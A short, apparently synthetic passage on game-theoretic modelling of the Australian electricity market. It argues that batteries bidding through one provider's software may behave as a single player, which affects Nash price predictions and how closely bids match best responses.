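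The difficulty in building a Nash model of the Australian market is deciding who the players are. Bids that look like mistakes for individual owners may be best responses for a group of batteries run by one provider. A model that treated each owner as an independent firm would predict too low a price even if the bidding software were perfectly rational. The software could also spare small owners mistakes like those of small Texas firms, because they no longer need their own traders. As more owners use it, bids may move closer to exact best responses, but it may become less accurate to assume that separately owned firms decide independently.
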